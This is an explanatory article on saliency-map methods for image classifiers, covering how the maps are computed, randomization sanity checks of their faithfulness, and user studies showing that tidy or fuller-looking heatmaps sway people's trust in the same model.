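# How clean-looking saliency maps influence judgments about which AI model is better

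## What saliency maps are and how they come to be used for judging models

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture that marks which parts of an input supposedly mattered for a model's output. The input is usually a photograph or medical scan, and the model is usually a neural network that uses the pixels to compute a score for each label ("fox", "dog", "bus") and answers with the highest-scoring one. Each score depends on millions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can find the reasons for an answer by looking at them directly. A saliency method is a procedure that computes a map from a network and an input. Developers use the maps to look for errors, and a doctor may see one next to an automated diagnosis.

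People also use saliency maps to judge models. Suppose two classifiers correctly label a photograph "fox" and have about the same accuracy on the test images, and a developer has to choose which one to ship. One model's saliency map shows a compact warm patch over the animal, while the other's shows specks scattered over the fox, grass and sky. Choosing the model with the compact patch seems sensible, because a network that relies on the fox itself has presumably learned what foxes look like and should work better on photographs of foxes in new places.

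Heatmaps can expose a badly trained network. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. In those pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on further pictures from the same search but scored only 82% when tested. The heatmaps showed that it relied on face and hairstyle. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test. They also reported that untrained people could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by the networks' explanations alone.

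Whether the same reasoning works for the foxes depends, to begin with, on how software draws the picture.

### From a gradient to a picture

Write $x$ for the image, $x_i$ for one of its pixel values and $S_c(x)$ for the network's score for label $c$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to read by eye. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is no weighted sum, but very close to any one image it behaves roughly like one, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient of the score:

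$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that a slight change to pixel $i$ would change the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, a computation also used in training. Simonyan and colleagues expected the large values to fall on the object, and entered the method in the object-finding contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their method learned from image labels alone and had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did not have that restriction. So almost from the beginning, a map was considered successful if it highlighted the object.

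Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed a reason. Most image networks of the time contained ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. The score is then a surface of facets, and its slope can jump at every crease. When the researchers shifted a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, the network's answer stayed right while the gradient at a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $\epsilon_j$:

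$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Averaging fades specks that appear in one copy but not the next. With no correct map to compare against, the researchers chose the settings by eye. They used noise at 10–20% of the pixel range and about 50 copies, after which the picture hardly changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains what the averaging computes. As long as the gradients keep their signs, the result is the exact gradient of a different model, whose score is a blurred version of the original's. This no longer holds if the software takes absolute values before averaging, because the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model.

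The colour scale also affects how a saliency map looks. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels usually have much higher gradients than the rest, and that the map may come out almost entirely black unless the software caps those values.

Multiplying the gradient by the image gives a different kind of clean-up. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, wrote that this simple step could substantially improve saliency maps:

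$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The product of the gradient and the input estimates how much setting pixel $i$ to zero would lower the score. It also carries the photograph's own pixel values into the map. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that a sharp edge in the photograph can therefore appear in the map even where the gradient has none. Black pixels have the value zero in the usual encoding, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network depends on it.

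Integrated Gradients repairs a blind spot of both formulas. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated it with a toy network that has one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. The method therefore picks a neutral baseline $x'$, for photographs usually an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from baseline to input:

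$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy case, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input receives a credit of 1, which is the whole change. In general, the credits of all the pixels add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. With a black baseline, however, the factor in front of the integral again makes the photograph's outlines appear in the map and leaves its black parts blank.

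Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Let $a$ be the output of a ReLU and $R$ the signal that arrives at it from the layers above. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ down wherever $a$ is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a condition, that $R$ be positive too:

$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[a > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\cdot R$$

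At each layer of the network, Guided Backpropagation discards everything that counts against the answer, leaving a clean outline of the object. The paper that introduced the method promoted its sharper pictures but acknowledged in a figure caption that it computes no true gradient but "rather an imputed version". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, and that they barely change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. The maps also carry less information than their clean look suggests. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 paid workers maps computed for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object it was. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53% of the time with deconvolution,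 an older, related method whose maps look less clean.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, stays out of pixel space. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid $A^k$, with $Z$ cells, to get one weight per grid, and then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

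$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a standard network of the period, the result has 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches those 196 numbers over the whole photograph and interpolates between them, which produces smooth blobs. The picture therefore cannot show specks, whatever the network does with individual pixels.

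The same network could produce both the fox with the patch, using Grad-CAM, and the fox with the specks, using the raw gradient. A comparison of two models is therefore meaningful only if the method, its settings and the colour scale are the same for both. Even then, the choice of method can affect which model looks better. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

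### Tidiness, plausibility and faithfulness

Three properties of a saliency map are easy to confuse. Tidiness is how sharp, compact and free of noise it looks. Plausibility is how well it matches the reasons a person would expect for the model's output. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When researchers ask people to rate explanations, they rate plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

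For a plausible map that is unfaithful, take a photograph from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Grad-CAM highlights the potted plant, and a viewer concludes that the network recognised the plant by the plant. In fact the network also drew on other parts of the image. The error comes from the averaging step: one weight per grid cannot express that a pattern counts for the label in one corner and against it in another. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies gradient and feature map cell by cell,

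$$\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

and for networks that end in a single fully connected layer Draelos and Carin proved that this gives exactly the locations that raised the score. They then put the two kinds of map side by side for 250 image-label pairs and asked paid workers to compare them. For most kinds of object the workers found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers called Grad-CAM the better focused and 13% called HiResCAM so. The preferred map was the wrong one. The flaw depends on the network's design, however. In networks that average each feature map just before the last layer, as standard ResNets do, the two methods give identical pictures.

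A faithful map can also look grainy. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) asked whether the grain in a raw gradient map is really noise. They measured grain by how much of the map consists of fine spatial detail, and trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bend. Sharper bends produced grainier maps across three datasets. Their theory links the grain to the network's reliance on fine detail in the image, so a grainy map of such a network is accurate. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by describing a simpler substitute for the network, and the paper gives a way to measure the resulting gap between the explanation and the original network.

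Faithfulness is a matter of degree and has to be tested separately. One common test is to cover part of the image and measure how far the model's score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues compared saliency maps with such measurements, using a rank correlation on which 1 would be perfect agreement. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.17 and their own best variant scored 0.26. Their variant was the most faithful method they tried, but it still left most of the pattern in the measurements unexplained.

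### What a single glance merges

The developer with the two foxes is answering three questions at once: whether the map is true to the model, whether the model uses the right evidence, and whether the model is better. Covering pixels or altering weights helps test whether the map is true. Judging the evidence requires someone who knows the task and can say what should count. Whether the model is better depends on how often it is right, especially on data unlike its training data, and this can be measured without a heatmap.

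These questions can easily have different answers. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a true map highlights the water, as Draelos and Carin note, and anyone who grades maps by their overlap with the boat will blame the map for the model's flaw. The doctor and nurse example shows the opposite danger. The map highlighted the person's face, which seems reasonable, but the network was still using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical case in which a false map is useful. A text classifier comes with a heatmap that marks random meaningful words whenever the answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users who trust the nicer-looking heatmaps will make better decisions but learn nothing about how the classifier works.

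A messy map is just as hard to interpret, because it can have at least three causes. One is that the method may be at fault. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues overwrote a corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a square of random values. The trained network's accuracy hardly changed, yet its gradient maps highlighted the square, which held no information about the label. This finding and that of Mehrpanah and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a gradient measures sensitivity, and a network can stay slightly sensitive to pixels that never help it reach an answer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise reflects the model or the method, and smooths it out with SmoothGrad. Method errors can also put a tidy highlight in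 the wrong place. On chest scans, Draelos and Carin found Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the heart and body wall for lung findings, while HiResCAM showed that the same network had used the lungs.

A speckled map may also reflect a problem with the model. If a network's answer depends on a few stray pixels, an accurate map will look speckled, and a developer would be right to avoid that network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that ordinary training produced noisy, diffuse maps, while adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke mistakes, produced sharper maps that were sometimes brittle.

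A saliency map can also be scattered when neither the model nor the method is at fault, because the evidence itself is spread out, as with a disease that affects the whole lung. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients also marked the leaf it sat on. They accepted the leaf as possible evidence, since butterflies of that kind do sit on leaves. They reported that no experiment they could think of could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the method, so they turned to axioms.

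Most researchers went by appearance instead. Adebayo and colleagues observed that visual appeal had often guided the design of saliency methods. This weakens the developer's inference even before we consider either fox. If people keep the methods whose maps look clean and land on the object, then a clean map on the object is partly a product of that selection, which makes it weaker evidence about the network.

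## Clear heatmaps from networks that have learned nothing

A neural network with random weights cannot tell a fox from a bus, but software can still compute a saliency map for it. If that map looks like a trained network's map, the maps carry no information about what the training achieved. Adebayo and colleagues based their 2018 tests on this comparison.

### Randomizing the weights, then the labels

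The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. In one version, called cascading randomization, the researchers took Inception v3, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, and randomized its weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps for the same photographs and compared them with the trained network's maps. In a second version they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. They repeated both versions on smaller networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

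The second test shuffles the labels of the training images instead of changing the weights, so an image of a 3 might be labelled 7. The researchers trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. Their weights were no longer random, but they held no information about how a digit's shape relates to its name. Adebayo and colleagues gave a medical parallel, arguing that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

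The researchers used four measures of similarity to assess how far a map had changed. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels of each map by score and compare the two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. One kept the sign of each score, which shows whether a pixel counted for or against the label, and the other used absolute values, which show only how strongly it counted. The third, SSIM (structural similarity), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four were close to zero when the researchers compared real maps with pure noise.

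The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. On every network and dataset, the maps from these two methods stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The researchers also tested Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network and a copy with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

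Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their heatmaps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after many steps of randomization, and the unsigned measures stayed high. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The same pixels remained strong, but whether they counted for or against the answer was now random. A heatmap that shows only strength hides that change. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could conceivably mistake such maps, computed from a network trained on shuffled labels, for legitimate ones.

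### Why the picture survives

A small example shows why gradient times input can produce a clear heatmap from a network that has learned nothing. The example uses an image of 20 pixels, in which 16 are black, with the value zero, and four form a bright stroke. It also uses two linear models, one trained and one with random weights. Each model's gradient is equal to its weights.

| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Product | Random weight | Product |
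|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 16 black pixels | 0 | any | 0 | any | 0 |

Both maps show the stroke on a clean black background. Ignoring signs, the rank correlation between them is 0.99, and it cannot fall below 0.97 whatever the order of the four products, because nearly all of the agreement comes from the shared zeros. With signs included, the correlation is 0.00. The raw gradient is not multiplied by the image, so it shows the weights of all 20 pixels, including the black ones, and the random model's map looks like static.

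Real digits behave the same way. Before the full study, Adebayo's group argued in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the numerical result for Integrated Gradients to two choices. The comparison included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and always score zero with a black baseline, whatever the network. It also ignored the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the signed correlation went to zero. The unsigned correlation fell sharply and levelled off at about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying a digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers. In the table above, the figure for the four lit pixels alone is also 0.4.

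Sundararajan and Taly also blamed the display for the visual similarity. When positive and negative scores were shown in separate channels, parts of an 8 flipped from one to the other as the network degraded. On a randomized network, the sum of the scores also shrank towards zero, along with the change in output that it measures, but the software hid this by stretching every map to full brightness. They added that none of this proved the methods trustworthy. The full study reported the signed correlations as well, so by then the two groups agreed on the numbers. Anyone who judges by the usual picture can still be misled, because it leaves out these changes.

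Outlines can survive even where no black background helps. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. Write $a_p = 1$ if the ReLU at position $p$ is on and $a_p = 0$ if it is off. Away from the border, the gradient of the output $\ell$ at pixel $p$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions of the filter. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine ReLUs at and around the pixel are on. In a uniform stretch of sky they are all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same value. At the edge of an object the pattern changes and the value changes with it. So the outline appears in the map whatever numbers the filter contains. This is why an edge detector makes such a good comparison: it too marks the fox, because the fox has a contour, and a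 viewer who expects the fox to matter will read the contour as a reason.

Guided Backpropagation goes further and redraws the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, derived this for a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights. The network multiplies each small patch $y$ of the image by each filter $w$, and the ReLU stays on only if $w^\top y > 0$, that is, if the filter happens to resemble the patch. The backward pass adds up those filters, each multiplied by an output weight. In the raw gradient, half the output weights are negative, the filters cancel, and the result is noise. Guided Backpropagation throws the negative ones away. What is left is a sum of random filters that all lean towards the patch, and their average points exactly along it:

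$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}(w^\top y > 0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. Repeating the sum for every patch approximately recovers the input image, whichever label the developer asks about. The averaging works because the filters are small. On the order of a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a network whose units each connect to every pixel, 4,096 random units gave only noise.

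After training, the map recovers only part of the image. The first layer of a trained image network responds mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. In VGG-16, most of the background vanished and a crisp cat remained. The map was nearly the same when the last, fully connected layers had random weights. Those layers turn the detected patterns into a label, so the map hardly depended on how the network chose the label, even though it looks like a thoughtful selection of evidence. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed, so it cannot explain why the network chose either label.

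### Is the test fair?

Several researchers have since disputed what failing the randomization test proves. A digit in MNIST is the only thing in the picture, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do so too. The maps then match even if the saliency method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, described this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. They argued that ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since most show one centred object.

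They designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something other than the obvious object. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and based the label only on the photograph from the espresso's group of classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both pictures. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one, as did the raw gradient.

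Guided Backpropagation therefore does not always ignore the weights, and the original paper's description of it as independent of the model was too sweeping. This is consistent with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. A network trained to disregard baboons can filter them out in its convolutional layers, and Guided Backpropagation would then redraw only what gets through. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concluded more generally that a sanity check tests a combination of method, model and task. For example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied one variant of Guided Backpropagation to several detectors and singled out one of them, labelled FRN, as failing. This objection does little to reassure someone comparing fox classifiers, because the original test found the maps insensitive on photographs of a single centred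 animal.

A second objection concerns the scoring. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomization test with an occlusion test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The results differed sharply. Guided Backpropagation did badly on randomization but clearly beat the raw gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on occlusion.

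Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated static have a covariance of about zero, so they look as different as the measure can reasonably register. A method can therefore earn an excellent score just by being noisy, and raw gradients are noisy. In this test tidiness is a handicap, which is the reverse of the bias in human viewers, and no better as a guide to the truth.

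The rest comes from randomizing the network from the output downwards. While only the top layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same patterns as before, and strong signals from them tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues calculated that if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution no more than about 3% of the time. Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomizing one layer late in the network left the outputs strongly correlated with the old ones, so an accurate explanation should stay similar too. Binder and colleagues accepted that an explanation should respond to the weights, but they advised using the test only as a pass or fail check and never to rank the methods that pass.

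However, a map can do well in their occlusion test just by tracing edges, because blurring the sharpest parts of a photograph takes information away from any network. Guided Backpropagation's result therefore doesn't show that its maps reflect how a particular network makes its decisions. Binder and colleagues themselves called the test imperfect because it gives the network partly implausible images. The method still scores well on such measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compares methods on VGG-16. After the researchers had chosen the best layer for Guided Backpropagation, the strongest point on its map fell on the object in 88% of cases, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients and 46% for a random map.

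Hedström and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the test, proposing two variants in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One averages over samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the comparison of two maps with a measure of how much more complex an explanation becomes once every weight is random. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents these variants as remedies for two known problems with the test, the order in which researchers randomize the layers and their choice of similarity measure. The complexity variant assumes that an explanation of a random network should look more disordered than one of a trained network.

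### What a pass is worth

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. The condition is not sufficient. Software that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and printed the resulting static would pass, because its maps would change completely with every change to the network, but they would explain nothing. Grad-CAM also passes, yet Draelos and Carin found it highlighting evidence that the network had not used.

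Researchers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from the randomization test than it supports. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduced a modified version of gradient times input. On a network fitted to randomized data, the ordinary version still showed the shape of a 3, but the modified version did not. The change removes a misleading outline, but it doesn't establish whether the new maps are right about a network that works. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports little similarity between the saliency maps of an image classifier called HiT before and after it was randomized, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that the maps depend on the weights.

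*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomization test more carefully. It explains a weather model's forecasts with Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the two methods that had given the split result on photographs. The researchers randomized all the weights at once, with five different seeds, and also compared the random networks' explanations with one another, a control that the original test lacked. For both methods, the trained model's explanations resembled those of the random models less than the random models' explanations resembled each other. This held on 50 forecasts picked at random and on 50 with especially large errors. The researchers compared the maps with Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, because most scores were close to zero and would have inflated Spearman's rank correlation, as the black pixels of MNIST did.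 In a separate deletion test, removing the inputs with the highest scores changed the forecast more than removing others. Together, the two tests are much stronger evidence for the explanations than either is alone, though only for this model and this kind of data.

SmoothGrad, whose maps had changed substantially in the shuffled-label test of 2018, did less well in a recent agricultural study. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained a MobileNetV2 network to recognise 38 classes of diseased and healthy leaves with over 99% accuracy, then randomized its layers, starting from the top. The table gives the rank correlation between the original maps and the new ones.

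| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a random classifier, the network could no longer name a disease, but its SmoothGrad maps remained close to the originals. Saini and Manikandan concluded that SmoothGrad partly fails the check and that image structure determines much of what it shows. Binder and colleagues' objection applies here, because almost all the convolutional layers were still the trained ones at that stage, so some similarity was to be expected. The check also covered only 40 images, all of apple leaves. Still, the result affects how to interpret the study's finding that SmoothGrad's strongest point fell on diseased tissue in over 60% of images, about twice as often as Grad-CAM's. Diseased spots differ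 sharply in colour and texture from the leaf around them, so a method that follows the image would highlight them whatever the network had learned.

### Choosing between two checkpoints

Developers save a network's state many times during training and then pick one of these checkpoints at the end. The checkpoints share an architecture and differ only in their weights. If a saliency method gives nearly the same map for trained and random weights on photographs of the relevant kind, it offers no basis for ranking the checkpoints. Given a photograph of a fox, it would show the fox clearly for the best checkpoint, the worst checkpoint and the untrained network.

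Maps from different architectures can differ for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. Nie and colleagues got sharper Guided Backpropagation maps from random networks by adding filters. Deconvolution, an older related method, gave pure noise on one random network and a recognisable cat once they inserted a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. None of these networks had learned anything, so a developer who preferred the clearer map would have been choosing a filter count or a pooling layer.

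Even a method that responds to the weights may not respond to the differences that matter. Saini and Manikandan also compared their centrally trained model with four models trained by federated learning, in which several farms train a shared model without pooling their images. The federated models were 98.1% to 98.7% accurate, against 99.3% for the central one. Their SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.67 with the central model's maps, lower than the 0.75 for the central model with its classifier destroyed. The two comparisons used different sets of images, so the gap is only indicative, but by this measure the network that could no longer classify was closer to the central model than the working federated models were. Grad-CAM ranked the working models above the broken one, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 against 0.39. A developer who wants to compare checkpoints by their heatmaps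 can first break one checkpoint on purpose and check, on the same images, whether its map gets worse.

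## How the look of a heatmap changes trust in one and the same model

The developer with the two foxes sees two networks and two heatmaps, so a preference for one fox could come from either the network or the heatmap. Researchers can isolate the heatmap's effect by keeping the network the same and changing only the heatmap. If people trust the network more with one heatmap than with another, the extra trust cannot come from the network performing better.

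### Two small studies that favour the fuller map

Grad-CAM sometimes colours only part of an object, or only one of several dogs in a photograph. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, traced this to the averaging step. In their worked example, the feature maps have 80 cells each, and three patterns belonging to one object fill 15, 4 and 2 of them. Grad-CAM averages over all 80 cells, so the patterns get weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts of the object fade from the picture. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead:

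$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

Here $Y^c$ is the score for label $c$ after a smooth transformation. In the example, the coefficients $\alpha$ cancel the effect of each pattern's size, so all three parts are equally bright and the heatmap covers the whole object.

The researchers tested whether people would trust a network more when shown Grad-CAM++ maps instead of Grad-CAM maps. They recruited 13 people who knew nothing about deep learning and showed them 250 photographs, each with both kinds of map from the same VGG-16 network. Each photograph was worth one point, divided according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and the other 84.23 went to "same".

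Chattopadhyay and colleagues took this as strong evidence of greater trust in the model. But they had asked viewers to pick the map that best described the object, which a person can do without any opinion about the network. The photographs also came from five classes on which the network did especially well, so the study couldn't show whether viewers would trust the network less where it failed.

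In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) asked people which of two heatmaps made them trust a system more. The system was a network that lists which of 85 kinds of LEGO brick are visible in a photograph of a pile. Ten people each answered ten questions, comparing a Grad-CAM map with one from LIME, which divides the image into patches and fits a simple linear model to find which patches raise the score. They did not see what the network had predicted. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM.

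There was little reason to trust the network. It got 84.71% of the brick labels right, but no photograph showed more than 10 of the 85 kinds, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right at least 88% of the time. The shortfall was partly deliberate, because the researchers had trained the network to err toward false alarms rather than missed bricks. But they also described it as relatively untrained and often unable to tell the bricks apart.

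Neither sample can support a general conclusion. Ten answers from one person are not independent, so the LEGO study is closer to 10 observations than to 100. If each of ten people leaned one way or the other at random, eight or more would lean the same way in about 11% of such studies. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used many photographs but only 13 viewers. A forced choice also hides the size of the effect, since someone with a slight preference gives the same answer as someone with a strong one. Cian and colleagues described their evaluation as qualitative and not formal.

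### What makes a map look right

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied the step before trust, when a viewer decides whether a heatmap matches the object. They computed Grad-CAM maps for one network, a ResNet-50, and deliberately picked maps that fitted the object badly. Write $G$ for the pixels of the object and $S$ for the highlighted pixels. Two ratios describe the fit:

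$$\text{share of the object covered} = \frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{share of the highlight on the object} = \frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|}$$

An overshooting map covered at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of its highlight lay on the object. An undershooting map covered at most 25% of the object, and at least 75% of its highlight lay on it. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine renderings of the same map with different display settings and picked every one they thought captured the object faithfully. The 90 participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine renderings for overshooting maps and 2.41 for undershooting ones. They were fairly tolerant of maps that highlighted at least three times as much background as object, as long as the highlight covered most of the object.

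The instructions may have contributed to this result, because two of their three criteria rewarded coverage. Participants judged whether the highlight covered the object, whether it covered the most characteristic parts, and whether it stayed within the object. Still, the preference fits the votes for Grad-CAM++, which differs visibly from Grad-CAM mainly by covering more of the object. It also fits Draelos and Carin's comparison, in which workers found the bigger but less accurate maps better focused.

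Tidiness, which Zhao and colleagues measured by entropy, also mattered. Entropy is low when a map is nearly binary, with a bright patch on a dark ground, and high when it contains many intermediate values. People tended to accept more renderings of near-binary maps, especially if the maps overshot. The evidence is somewhat uneven. In the analysis of how many renderings people accepted, the average effect of entropy was smaller than its margin of error, although the effect varied significantly with the kind of misfit. An analysis of individual choices found a clear effect for two of the three display styles. The result also has a mechanical explanation, because a near-binary map looks much the same at all nine settings, so someone who accepts one rendering will probably accept most of the others.

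The display style changed people's judgments even when the underlying saliency values stayed the same. Each participant saw either heatmaps, contour lines or plain masks, which show only whether a pixel's value exceeds a threshold. For overshooting maps, people accepted an average of 3.90 heatmaps, 4.24 contour plots and 2.63 masks. In one case, a participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear, while another accepted only three masks made from the same saliency map. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first viewer ignored the dimmer areas around the bear, which a mask shows as boldly as the rest. People preferred a low threshold for undershooting maps and a high one for overshooting maps, where it removes some of the highlighting outside the object. A developer who adjusts the colour scale until the picture looks right can therefore make a network look better without changing it.

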